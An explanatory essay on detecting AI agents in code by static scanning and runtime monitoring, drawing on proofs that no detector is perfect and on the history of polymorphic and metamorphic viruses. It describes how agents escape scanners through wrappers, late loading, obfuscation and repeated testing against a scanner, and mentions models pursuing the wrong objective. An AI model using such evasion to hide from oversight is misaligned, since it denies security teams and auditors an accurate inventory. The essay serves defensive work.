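# Can Code Scanning Find Hidden or Self-Modifying AI Agents?

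## What an AI agent looks like in code, and two ways to search for it

Static detection of AI agents means examining source code or program files, without running them, to find out whether they contain software that a language model directs. A scanner needs little more than read access to a code repository, and it can check all of a company's repositories before any of the code runs. It is less clear whether static detection still works when the AI is not plainly visible in the code. A company may route every model call through an in-house service, a program may fetch its instructions only after it starts, a developer may deliberately disguise the code, and some agents change parts of themselves after the scan.

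Code scanning can find agents whose parts are named in the code. It misses many that ordinary engineering has obscured, and it is unreliable against someone who is trying to hide something. Finding an agent's parts is therefore good evidence that one is present, but a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Monitoring programs as they run catches some of the agents that scanning misses, but it also has limits on what it can detect.

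Antivirus companies faced a similar problem decades ago, when viruses began to change their appearance, and added tools that watch what a program does. It is still unclear how much of that experience applies to AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the replies to a US government inquiry on agent security and reports wide agreement that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

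### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model's outputs decide which actions the program takes next, such as tool calls or commands. A plain chatbot only returns text to a person. In an agent, ordinary code sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, and the code runs that tool and includes the result in the next prompt. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches some limit.

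The inquiry itself, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), uses a similar definition, describing an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Academic definitions vary more. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 deployed products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to choose among them and set four criteria instead: autonomy, complex goals, interaction with an environment, and generality. In practice, they looked for systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, had write access to a computer and could choose their tools. A scanner can detect some of these criteria more easily than others. Write access and a choice of tools show up in the code because someone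 has to connect the tools, but there is almost no sign of generality, which lies in the model, often on another company's servers.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a static analyser for agent programs, includes an example of about 25 lines that shows the marks of an agent. The program opens a small database as shared memory, defines a web-search tool, and connects to an outside email tool that requires approval for every use. It then creates two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A research agent may search the web and may hand the task over to an operations agent, which may send email. The final lines start the research agent on a request to look for recent updates and notify someone.

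No line of this program calls the email tool directly. The line `tools=[send_email]` connects the tool to the agent only because the agent framework, the library that supplies the loop, gives it that meaning. A conventional analyser that follows function calls would miss this connection, so the scanner needs rules specific to the framework. The file also doesn't show whether the program will send an email, because that depends on the model's output while the program is running.

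Scanner vendors have compiled long lists of such marks. Several examples in the table below come from the documentation for Trusera's *AI-BOM*, and Cisco's *AI BOM* sorts its findings into 30 types of component. Both products are named after the AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, agents, prompts, tools and AI libraries in a piece of software.

| Trace | Typical form | Why it can mislead |
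|---|---|---|
| Library import | `openai`, `langchain`, `crewai` | The program may never use the library |
| Web request to a model provider | `api.openai.com`, `api.anthropic.com` | The address may sit in a settings file elsewhere, or the request may go to an in-house relay |
| API key | A string beginning `sk-ant-` or `hf_` | Careful teams keep keys out of the repository |
| Model name | `gpt-4o`, `gemini-1.5-pro` | The name may appear in a comment or a price list |
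| Prompt | A block of instructions in plain language | Many programs assemble it while running or read it from a database |
| Tool definition | A function marked as a tool, or a list of tools given to an agent | Home-made frameworks use names of their own |
| Model weights | Files ending in `.gguf`, `.safetensors` or `.onnx` | Some of these formats also hold image and speech models |
| Configuration file | Settings for a tool server, or instructions for an agent | The file may belong to a programmer's coding assistant |

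A configuration file with instructions for a coding assistant shows that an agent may have worked on the code, but it doesn't show that the product contains an agent. ZeroPath's *AI Inventory*, the documentation of another commercial scanner, separates "Runtime" findings from "Dev Tool" findings for this reason.

Most single traces also don't prove that there is an agent. An import, a key and a model name together suggest that the program calls a model, but a translation feature would leave the same three traces. Tool definitions make an agent the more likely explanation, especially when the code feeds the tools' results back to the model.

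### Reading the code and watching it run

Static detection examines code or files without running them. NIST's glossary definition of a *static code analyzer* covers both source code and compiled code, the machine-level form in which most commercial software ships. Runtime monitoring observes a program while it runs, through its requests to the operating system (system calls), its network traffic, the credentials it uses or the computing resources it consumes. A test run falls between the two. NIST defines a *dynamic code analyzer* as a tool that executes a program, probes it and observes how it responds. Such a test covers only what the program did during the test, whereas monitoring can continue for as long as the program is in use.

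Detectors also differ in what they match. A signature is a fixed pattern whose presence identifies a known thing. NIST's definition of *signature* gives a binary string in a virus as an example. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) explains that matching is literal, so a signature that looks for an email attachment called "freepics.exe" fails if the attacker renames it "freepics2.exe".

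Behavioural detection identifies a program by what it does rather than how its code looks. Scarfone and Mell describe one form, anomaly-based detection, in which the system first builds a profile of normal activity. For instance, if web traffic averages 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, the system raises an alert when the share goes well above that. This can catch new threats, but it can also flag a large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month, if none took place while the system was building its profile.

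Static detection and runtime monitoring can each search for signatures or behaviour. A monitor that checks for connections to `api.anthropic.com` is matching a signature in a running program. A static analyser can examine behaviour without running the program, for example by tracing how data moves from a prompt to an email tool.

Both approaches make errors. Suppose a scanner's only rule is to flag every file that imports the `openai` library. One file imports the library for an abandoned experiment but never uses it, so the flag is a false positive. Another file contacts the model with a plain web request instead of the library. The scanner misses it, which is a false negative. Widening the rule to cover every outgoing web request would catch that file, but it would also flag unrelated programs such as a currency converter. Scarfone and Mell describe the same trade-off in intrusion detection,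 where reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. They note that many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss less.

Another file might call the model only for customers who have switched on an "assistant" setting. The scanner has no access to customers' settings, so a cautious one reports the call as possible for every customer. This is over-approximation, which means reporting everything a program might do, even though this produces false positives. Wang and colleagues use it deliberately, because no analyser can predict from the code what a model will output. For their example program, AgentFlow records that the research agent may search, that it may hand over, and that an email may follow.

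An analyser that over-approximates can still miss risks, because it over-approximates only the constructs it recognises. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had access to sensitive tools but had triggered no AgentFlow alarm, and found nine risks that AgentFlow should have reported. The main causes were custom wrappers, dynamically attached tools, and orchestration code that did not follow a framework's usual form.

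What counts as a false alarm also depends on the purpose of the search. The definitions under NIST's *False Positive* include reporting a vulnerability that does not exist and mistaking harmless content for malicious content. A company-approved customer-service agent is a correct hit in an inventory search, but would be a false positive if a virus scanner flagged it as malicious.

### Declared, wrapped, loaded late or hidden

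Four cases need separate treatment, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Openly declared AI is easy to find because the project's list of dependencies names an AI library and the code calls it. SafeDep's *Shadow AI in Code*, a vendor's guide to finding unreviewed AI, shows the resulting inventory entry, with the file and line number of the call.

Ordinary engineering can also obscure AI unintentionally, typically through a wrapper, which is a layer of code or an internal service between an application and the model it uses. Companies build wrappers for practical reasons, such as keeping API keys in one place, tracking costs or being able to change provider. The application's own repository may then contain only a call to a function named `summarise`. Even without a wrapper, a few lines of ordinary code can defeat a text search. AQtive Guard's *Discovering AI in Your Codebase*,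 an article from a scanner vendor, compares three ways to specify a model. A developer can write the name directly in the call, store it in a variable first, or let a function choose it depending on the circumstances. A simple scanner will probably find the name in the call, may miss it in the variable, and fails when a function chooses it. In the article's worked example, the name of a Claude model passes through an object that is defined in one file and used in another. The analyser has to trace the program's steps backwards from the call, and it reports two possible models because the code branches along the way.

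AI loaded at run time is either missing from the scanned files or not named in them. Developers call it dynamic loading when a program chooses or fetches code while it runs, and agents load much more than code this way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on model weights, prompts supplied at run time and the tool servers it connects to. System prompts and the initial contents of memory are not part of any software package. Servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, can add instructions to an agent's context while it works. A perfect scan of the repository might list such a server's address without showing what the server will offer next week. With closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, the company operating the agent cannot even check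 a fingerprint of the weights.

People who hide AI on purpose usually do it by obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse. Scarfone and Mell describe an equivalent in network attacks, called evasion, in which the attacker changes how the activity looks but not its effect. When a scanner misses AI by accident because of a wrapper, updating the rules can fix the problem, but someone who is hiding AI can study the new rules and change the code again.

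Declaring a library, wrapping it and loading a prompt late are everyday engineering practices that don't require bad intent, so a miss is not evidence of concealment. The code may not reveal the motive either. A program may download its prompt from a server so that an editor can revise the wording without a new release, or to keep the wording away from reviewers, and the download looks the same in both cases. In practice, the difference is whether the developer cooperates with the scanner. Cisco lets developers register an in-house model wrapper by hand, or label a component in a comment that its scanner reads. This fixes an accidental gap with little effort, but it doesn't help when someone does not want the component found.

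### Presence, reach and conduct

People who commission a scan may want to know whether AI is present, what it can reach, or what it will do. A scan can correctly report that AI is present and still tell them very little. *Not All AI BOMs Are Created Equal*, an article by the vendor Pillar Security, gives the example of an inventory that records an "internal productivity tool, uses OpenAI API". The tool's code contains several agents that pass work to one another, with nothing to stop a runaway loop.

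Reach means the tools, data and accounts that a model's output can cause a program to use. Static analysis can often give an upper bound on reach, provided that the tools appear in the code and the analyser recognises them. Actual reach may be much smaller because it also depends on permissions set outside the code. For example, an email tool may be connected to a test account that can't send messages to anyone.

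Conduct is the hardest of the three because it depends on the model, the inputs and whatever the tools return, and little of that is in the repository. NIST lists as one risk of agents that a model nobody has tampered with may still pursue the wrong objective. Scanning for imports or key formats can't distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one.

A company's security team mainly wants to know what AI is present and what it can reach, and it has the best access for finding out. Cisco's *Know Your AI Stack* lists typical worries: unapproved models in production, agents with more tools than anyone intended, and sensitive data flowing through AI without a clear record. Trusera divides the access a team can give its scanner into five levels. Reading files reveals imports and settings. Access to the container system shows which AI containers are running. Network and environment files expose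 model addresses and keys. Infrastructure templates describe the AI services the company sets up in the cloud, and live cloud credentials let the scanner query the provider to see which of them exist. A security team can also install monitoring on the machines, which few outsiders can do.

An auditor usually works with what the client shares, perhaps a selection of repositories, an inventory and some logs. The auditor can use these to check that each inventory entry is correct, but checking that the inventory is complete is much harder, and a clean scan does not prove that it is.

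Regulators tend to see even less, mostly documents and written answers, unless the law gives them a right to inspect. Public information is a poor substitute. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, which excludes products that companies use only internally, where outsiders have the least access.

By contrast, a malware analyst often starts with a compiled program from an infected machine, without source code, documentation or help from its author. But the analyst can run the program in an isolated environment as often as necessary, and examines its behavior first because the goal is to learn what it does to its victims. Computer virus research developed around this situation, and its earliest theoretical results concern how much anyone can conclude from the program alone.

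## Proofs that no detector can be perfect, 1984 to 2013

In November 1983 the American computer scientist Fred Cohen spent eight hours writing a virus for a weekly seminar on computer security. Cohen (1987) reported in *Computer Viruses* that in each of five trials on a shared Unix machine, the virus gave him every permission on the system in under an hour. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can separate viruses from all other software without error by examining their code.

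### A program that does the opposite

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a perfect detector could take any program's code and always correctly return "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen's counterexample is a program that contains this detector and runs it on the program's own code. If the detector returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and the detector was wrong. If the detector returns "not a virus", the program infects another program, so the detector was wrong again. Because this argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, no perfect detector can exist.

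The same construction works for AI. Take any detector that is supposed to determine whether a program ever calls a language model, and put it inside this program:

```
answer = detector(this_program)
if answer == "calls a model":
    stop
else:
    send a prompt to a model
```

If the detector returns "calls a model", the program stops without calling one, so the answer is a false positive. If the detector returns anything else, the program calls a model, so the answer is a false negative. If the detector runs forever, the program never calls a model, but the detector never gives an answer.

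The line that sends the prompt is in plain view in this program, so a scanner that looks for such lines would find it immediately. But no scanner can correctly determine, for every program, whether such a line will ever run.

In 1991, Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in Cohen's proof. As Selçuk, Orhan and Batur explain in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, the proof fails if the detector is itself a virus. Running the detector then infects something, so "virus" is the correct answer for any program that runs it. This exception is more realistic for AI, because a scanner that uses a language model to read code calls a model whenever it runs. It could therefore correctly answer "calls a model" for the program above.

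Another proof closes the gap by using the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. Cohen published a proof of this kind in 1989, and Evans gives a simple version in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that is easy to adapt. The adapted proof starts with an arbitrary program, blocks any model calls it would make itself, and adds a model call at the very end. The combined program calls a model only if the original program finishes, so a perfect AI detector would also solve the halting problem. This program doesn't contain the detector, so the proof holds even if the detector uses a model or its makers keep it secret.

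For instance, the original program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To be right about whether the combined program calls a model, a scanner would need the right answer to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that no such number exists.

### Altered copies and detection by behaviour

Cohen also proved that no method can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. He imagined two versions that each contain the comparison tool and run it on the pair. If the tool classifies them as equivalent, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If the tool classifies them as different, neither prints anything and they behave identically.

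The same limit applies to finding every altered copy of a known unwanted agent. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result for agents that combine a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can predict in every case whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous program.

Cohen concluded that detection by behaviour could not be perfect either. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself has written an altered copy of itself into another program, so it counts as a virus under his definition, although nobody would want to block it. Whether it does this depends on the source code it receives. Cohen reasoned that a behavioural detector would therefore have to recognise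 the triggering input by its appearance, which is the same problem as detecting a virus by its appearance.

This extension is less convincing than his main proof because it treats detection as predicting what a program will do. Evans points out that the impossibility result does not cover tools that watch a program closely and disrupt what it does, and he sees no theoretical reason why such tools could not be perfect. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, seems to contradict him by arguing that no runtime monitor can determine, for every program, whether the program's next action will break a policy.

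The two claims are compatible. A firewall can check the address of each connection a program requests before letting it through, so it does not have to work out in advance whether the program will contact a model. Someone still has to define what the firewall should stop, which both Cohen and Evans saw as the hard part of behavioural detection. A connection to a company's in-house relay, for example, is harder to classify than one to `api.openai.com`.

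### Questions about text and questions about behaviour

Three decades before Cohen's work, Henry Gordon Rice proved a far more general result. Rice's theorem is that no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), Rice worked with procedures that list whole numbers and concluded that there is no general method for learning anything about the list from the procedure. He added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

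Calling a model is not, strictly speaking, part of the result a program computes, since two programs can return the same answer when only one of them used a model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) covers this case with a theorem about observable behaviour, which includes operations that do not show up in a program's output. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of a statement a company might want to check. No analysis can always finish and be right about that statement for every possible program.

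Questions about a program's text are different. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem does not apply to structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Similarly, a scanner can always determine whether a file contains a certain import by reading the file to the end. The table shows how small changes in wording turn an easy question into an impossible one.

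| Question | Subject | Can a scanner always answer correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this file contain the line `import openai`? | Text | Yes |
| Will this program ever load the `openai` library? | Behaviour | No |
| Does this file contain the address `api.anthropic.com`? | Text | Yes |
| Will this program ever connect to that address? | Behaviour | No |
| Will this program connect to it within 1,000 steps, if its only input is a word of up to 20 letters? | Behaviour within limits | Yes in principle, by trying every input |

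An exact answer about a program's text may still be a poor answer to what the person running the scan wanted to know. The program may import a library and never use it, or build the library's name only at runtime.

Rice's paper also contains a more encouraging result, a method for listing every program that ever prints a particular number, such as 7. The method runs all the programs in turn, a little further each time, and adds a program to the list as soon as it prints 7. Every program that prints 7 is eventually listed. A program that is not on the list may never print 7, or it may need more time.

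Model calls follow the same pattern. A tester who runs a program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually catch it if it can call a model. But if no call has appeared, the tester cannot always confirm that the program will never make one, however long the testing continues.

A detector can also avoid one kind of error completely by accepting more of the other. In Evans's extreme cases, a detector that returns "virus" for everything has no false negatives, and one that never returns "virus" has no false positives. A more useful cautious rule for AI would flag every program that can open a network connection, start another program or load a model file. It would correctly clear a program that only does arithmetic, but it would also flag the currency converter, the web browser and most other business software. The rule works only if it covers every way a program can reach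 a model, which is difficult in a language such as Python, where a program can build new code from text and run it.

A detector may also leave some cases undecided. Selçuk and colleagues describe a scanner from 2005 that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour and returns either "yes" or "don't know". An inventory tool could likewise return "don't know" for any call whose destination it cannot determine, which would at least show a reviewer where to look.

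### A virus that no algorithm detects perfectly

Cohen wrote that, despite his proof, some detection scheme exists for any particular virus. His example virus left the number 1234567 in the first line of every file it infected, so a replacement for the computer's "run" command could check for that line and block the file from running. He added that an attacker who knew about this check could change the number to 123456.

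Cohen had proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, but that virus could differ from one detector to the next. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White (2000) showed that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong, even if analysts have a copy and understand it completely.

Their virus changes its own code as it spreads. Each copy runs a small built-in subroutine on its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise, the copy replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. In the original virus, the subroutine always returns "false", so the virus spreads.

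The random program in a copy of the virus could be any program, including a detector written to catch this virus. If that detector returns "true" for the copy that carries it as a subroutine, the copy exits and never spreads, so it is not a virus and the detector is wrong. If the detector returns "false", the copy spreads and the detector has missed it. Chess and White showed that every detector also fails under a looser standard, which allows it to confuse this virus with another one as long as the program is infected.

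Chess and White thought their result would have little practical effect, because no user would object if an antivirus product flagged one of these contrived programs, even a harmless one. All the widely used scanners of the time produced false positives on an enormous number of possible files, and nobody minded, because those files would never be on anyone's computer. Chess and White considered detection acceptable if it found all working copies of a virus, and preferably some minor variants, while wrongly flagging only a tiny share of the harmless programs that people actually have. They knew of no formal definition of this standard and suggested that theorists work on one.

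The standard also suits an AI inventory. A company that scans 5,000 repositories needs to know how often the scanner is wrong about programs like the company's, and the existence of a self-contradicting program doesn't affect that error rate.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's and Rice's results concern idealised machines with unlimited memory and time. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013) argued that malware researchers had become too used to calling their problems undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. They did not dispute the proofs, but objected that any attacker's machine has limited memory and time.

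Bueno and colleagues studied packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program so that a scanner cannot recognise it. The packed program restores the original code in memory when it runs. To define unpacking precisely, the researchers divided a program's memory into instructions and data. A program unpacks if it ever executes something outside its original instructions or writes to the memory that holds them.

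On an idealised machine, whether a program unpacks is undecidable. The proof uses an emulator called Rasputin, which runs other programs step by step and never unpacks. A modified version, Evil Rasputin, jumps into its data area when the emulated program halts. It therefore unpacks exactly when that program halts, so a perfect unpacking detector would solve the halting problem.

With bounded memory, the problem becomes decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. A machine with fixed memory has a finite number of configurations, where a configuration is everything that determines what the program will do next. The algorithm runs the program and counts its steps. If the count exceeds the number of configurations, at least one must have repeated. The program is then in a loop, so if it has not unpacked yet, it never will. The algorithm repeats this for every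 input up to a chosen size.

The number of steps is the problem. For an input of size *n* and a memory limit of *s* bits, Bueno and colleagues calculate that there are at most

2^(s+1) × 2^s × 2^((s+1)·2^s) × (n+1)

configurations. With a limit of only 3 bits, this is already about 550 billion times (*n* + 1). With 10 bits, the number has more than 3,000 digits. The formula overestimates, but a direct count is no help either. Evans uses the example of a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (He gives it as 81 digits, which is far too few.) Bueno and colleagues concede that on real computers their algorithm would take vastly longer than the lifetime of the universe.

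They therefore limited time instead of memory, and asked whether any input makes a program unpack within *t* steps. This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. Here the evidence is an input, and checking it means running the program on that input for *t* steps. Finding such an input is the hard part. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

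The proof turns a logic puzzle into a program. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable in a formula so that the whole formula is true. The program reads a proposed solution, checks it, and unpacks only if the solution is correct. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the program can unpack could therefore quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The number of combinations to try grows from 16 with 4 variables to about 10^30 with 100.

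Selçuk and colleagues note that people usually take "NP-complete" to mean that no efficient method exists for the worst case, although typical cases may be much easier and approximate methods may be good enough. Bueno and colleagues drew encouragement from hardware verification, where engineers have to prove that a chip design never enters a forbidden state. Hardware verification tools could handle designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s and around 5,000 by 2013. They improved by treating many similar states as one group, leaving out details that did not matter and collecting useful facts during the search. One successful technique looked only for errors that appear within a few steps, so it could miss later ones.

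Bueno and colleagues hoped that an antivirus program might one day guarantee that a file will not unpack for the next six months. They gave no definite answer on how many steps such a tool should check, and they left out packers that translate a program into the language of a custom emulator.

Their definition of unpacking also fits AI agents poorly. Rasputin runs whatever program it receives but never unpacks, because that program stays in the data area and only the emulator's own instructions execute. An ordinary Python interpreter runs scripts in much the same way. If an agent's model writes a new script and the interpreter runs it, the agent gains new behaviour, but the interpreter has not unpacked anything by this definition. A detector that relies on write-then-execute events to catch such agents would need to watch for new scripts as well as new machine code.

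### From the theorems to a working scanner

If a vendor claims that its tool correctly determines, for every possible program, whether that program will use AI, the theorems prove the claim false, and no test is needed. Chess and White drew the same conclusion about products said to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown". But the theorems don't give error rates, so if the vendor claims that its tool found 95% of the agents in a sample of real repositories, only a test can show whether that is true.

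These proofs also do little to explain the mistakes that scanners make in practice. The risks that Wang and colleagues' analyser missed came mostly from code that its rules did not recognise, such as custom wrappers. Better rules can deal with many such cases, and writing them does not require solving the halting problem.

Limits on time and memory help less with agents than with packed viruses. An agent's input includes every reply from the model and every result from its tools, so an exact analysis would have to consider every reply the model might give. Franco and Gershenson found that limiting the context, the values and the running time makes it possible to decide whether an agent is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with a full description of the agent. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous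 amount of time, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. They also showed that agents that are safe separately can behave unsafely as a group, so checking each agent in a company's inventory would not establish that they are safe together.

Chess and White's reassurance holds for developers who have no interest in the scanner, because they have no reason to write such contrived programs. But someone who wants to avoid detection can test code against the scanner and keep changing it until the scanner stops flagging it. This requires no knowledge of Rice's theorem, and often no more than a change like Cohen's from 1234567 to 123456. Virus writers did this for years and later automated it.

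## Virus scanners against code that changes its form, 1987 to 2007

The first antivirus programs looked for fixed sequences of bytes, much as a simple AI scanner looks for `import openai`. Over the next twenty years, virus writers removed those sequences in stages. They encrypted the virus, then varied the routine that decrypted it, and finally made all of the virus's code change from copy to copy. Antivirus companies usually found something else that stayed the same, but each new method took more effort or computing time than the last.

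### Fixed signatures and constant decryptors

Vienna, a virus from 1987, copied the same code into every program it infected. Such viruses were easy to find, as Nachenberg (1997) explains in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*. An analyst picked a sequence of instructions that occurred in every copy of the virus but in no other program, and added it to the scanner's list of signatures. The scanner then searched each file for every sequence on the list.

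This was slow on the PCs of the time, so antivirus companies took shortcuts. Most viruses were under 4 kilobytes long and attached themselves to the start or end of a file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Other scanners began at a program's first instruction and followed its jumps to the place where a virus would normally be. These shortcuts relied on habits that virus writers could change, and some later viruses put themselves in the middle of a program.

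*Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) identifies Cascade, from 1988, as the first virus to encrypt its own code. Encryption made the main part of the virus, its body, look different from copy to copy. But a processor can't run encrypted instructions, so every copy needed a short unencrypted routine, the decryptor, to restore the body in memory. Cascade's decryptor never changed, so scanners could search for that instead.

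Nachenberg writes that most decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough to recognise the virus. But because decryptors were small, their signatures had to be short, and shorter signatures are more likely to match a harmless program by chance. Antivirus companies therefore added a second check. When a scanner found a suspected decryptor, it tried a few simple ways of undoing the encryption and looked for a known virus in the decrypted code.

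The number of forms a virus can take is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. In *How to measure polymorphism?* (1993), Bontchev, of the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, pointed out that the Cascade virus had 65,536 possible forms, all with the same decryptor. Another virus, Bad Boy, shuffled eight of its parts into any order, which gives 40,320 versions. One ordinary signature found every version because the parts stayed the same.

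### The Mutation Engine

In 1990 a new family of viruses by Mark Washburn, which includes 1260, began to vary the decryptor as well. Each copy's decryptor did the same job with different instructions. Viruses that do this are called polymorphic. Scanners could still find some of them with a wildcard signature, a pattern in which certain bytes may have any value, but others had no such pattern.

The Mutation Engine, which appeared in 1992, made this technique available to other virus writers. It was a ready-made component, written by someone who used the name Dark Avenger, that gave each copy of a virus a new decryptor. Bontchev found that the decryptors had only one byte in common, and its position varied.

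In May 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) quoted the British antivirus researcher Alan Solomon, who considered the engine "not a threat" but called polymorphic viruses in general "a major pain". Bontchev tested scanners by generating about 9,470 different copies with the engine and counting how many each scanner missed. His results, which appeared in June in VIRUS-L Digest (1992), a mailing list about viruses, were less reassuring than Solomon had been, including those for Solomon's own scanner, FindVirus.

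| Scanner | Copies missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| McAfee SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19, updated 3 June | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital Dispatch's detector, for this engine only | 0 | 0% |

A bulletin in McAfee's name advertised SCAN's result as "99.95% effectiveness". (McAfee told Bontchev that the bulletin was not its own.) Bontchev replied that SCAN had failed, as had every other scanner that missed even one copy. He accepted a detection rate of 90% or more across all known viruses, but he thought a scanner had to detect every copy of a particular virus to count as detecting that virus.

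Ször and Ferrie explain in *Hunting For Metamorphic* why it matters if a scanner misses even a small share of infected files. If a user replaces every flagged file with a clean backup, the copies of the virus that the scanner missed remain on the machine and can infect the clean files. Over many rounds, the undetected share can grow from 10% to 100%, until every file is infected and the scanner finds nothing.

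Virus Bulletin (1992), a trade journal, described an opposing camp that considered a detection rate of 99% or even less to be enough. A few detections would show that the machine was infected, and the owner could then delete every program and reinstall from clean originals. This works if the only aim is to notice an infection, because a scanner that misses 7.9% of copies at random has about a one in 100 billion chance of missing all of ten infected files. But an AI agent doesn't usually copy itself across a company's repositories. If it exists in only one place, the scanner has one chance to find it and, at the same miss rate, would overlook about one agent in thirteen.

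Even a perfect score did not prove that a scanner was reliable. *Virus Bulletin*'s technical editor, who also wrote F-Prot, later ran his scanner overnight on just over a million Mutation Engine samples, and it detected them all. By the usual statistical rule, a scanner that misses none of a million random samples probably has a true miss rate below three in a million. The engine could produce billions of forms, so thousands might still escape detection.

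Otto Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, suggested that an analyst could do better than testing by proving that a detector catches every decryptor the engine can generate. The analyst would work out how the engine generates decryptors, derive the full set from this, and design the detector to cover it. This does not conflict with the proofs that no detector is perfect for all programs, because it concerns the output of one known engine. The developer of Digital Dispatch's detector told Bontchev that he had based it on a full analysis of what the engine could generate, but he did not offer a formal proof.

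The engine was flawed too, and sometimes produced a copy whose decryptor did nothing and whose body was not encrypted. Bontchev noted that these copies were very hard to detect by their decryptor, since there was hardly any decryptor to find. A scanner that looks only for decryptors can miss such a copy, even though an old-fashioned signature could have matched its unencrypted body.

Sharing the engine also made viruses easier to catch. A scanner that recognised the engine's output could find every virus that used it, including Pogue, Dedicated, Fear and Groove, without a separate signature for each. *Virus Bulletin* expected such scanners to detect a newly discovered virus, MtE-Cryptlab, without being updated. Popular agent frameworks help scanners find AI agents in the same way, because one rule for a framework covers thousands of programs that have little else in common.

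### Letting the virus decrypt itself

No matter how much a decryptor varies, it must restore the same virus body before the virus can run. Antivirus researchers took advantage of this by running suspicious files in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor. Beaucamps credits the Russian researcher Eugene Kaspersky with developing the method in 1992.

In Nachenberg's description, the scanner loads a file into the emulator and runs it. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the decryptor restores the virus body in the emulator's memory. At regular intervals, the scanner uses ordinary signatures to search the parts of memory that the program has changed. The virus can't do any damage because the emulator is sealed off from the real machine. The scanner can also identify the exact virus because it matches the body rather than a few bytes of the decryptor.

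Emulation greatly reduced the work for antivirus companies. Nachenberg estimated that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while a researcher with an emulator could add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours. Alwil's AVAST! scanner scored 100% on the polymorphic samples in a January 1997 comparison (Virus Bulletin, 1997).

The main difficulty is deciding when to stop running a program. Most files are clean, so the scanner can't wait for a virus to appear. Nachenberg compares two extremes. Running each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no user would wait that long. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but the scanner would miss any virus that began with enough do-nothing instructions. Virus writers exploited such limits. Bistro, a virus from 2000, could run millions of useless steps before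 it did anything else.

An emulator also has to imitate the real machine closely enough for the virus to work. Nachenberg's example is a decryptor written for an older processor, which would fail in an emulator of a newer one. Emulating each file on all 20 or so types of processor would find it, but would make the scanner too slow to use. Ször and Ferrie describe viruses that spread only under certain conditions. If a virus replicates only from Monday to Friday, a test on a Sunday may find nothing. Magistr infected files only if it had a working internet connection.

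That last condition is normal for an AI agent. If its model runs on another company's servers, an emulator without network access will show the agent preparing a request and then failing. The prompt may appear in memory and provide useful evidence, but the agent will never take the actions that depend on the model's reply. An emulator could eventually expose a traditional virus because the virus carried all the code it needed, whereas an agent's most important part, the model, can be on a server the emulator can't reach.

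### Viruses with no constant body

Emulators looked for a body that was the same in every copy, but from 1997 some virus writers made the body change too. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole code each time it spreads, so the new copy does the same things with different instructions. Ször and Ferrie quote a definition from another researcher, Igor Muttik: "Metamorphics are body-polymorphics."

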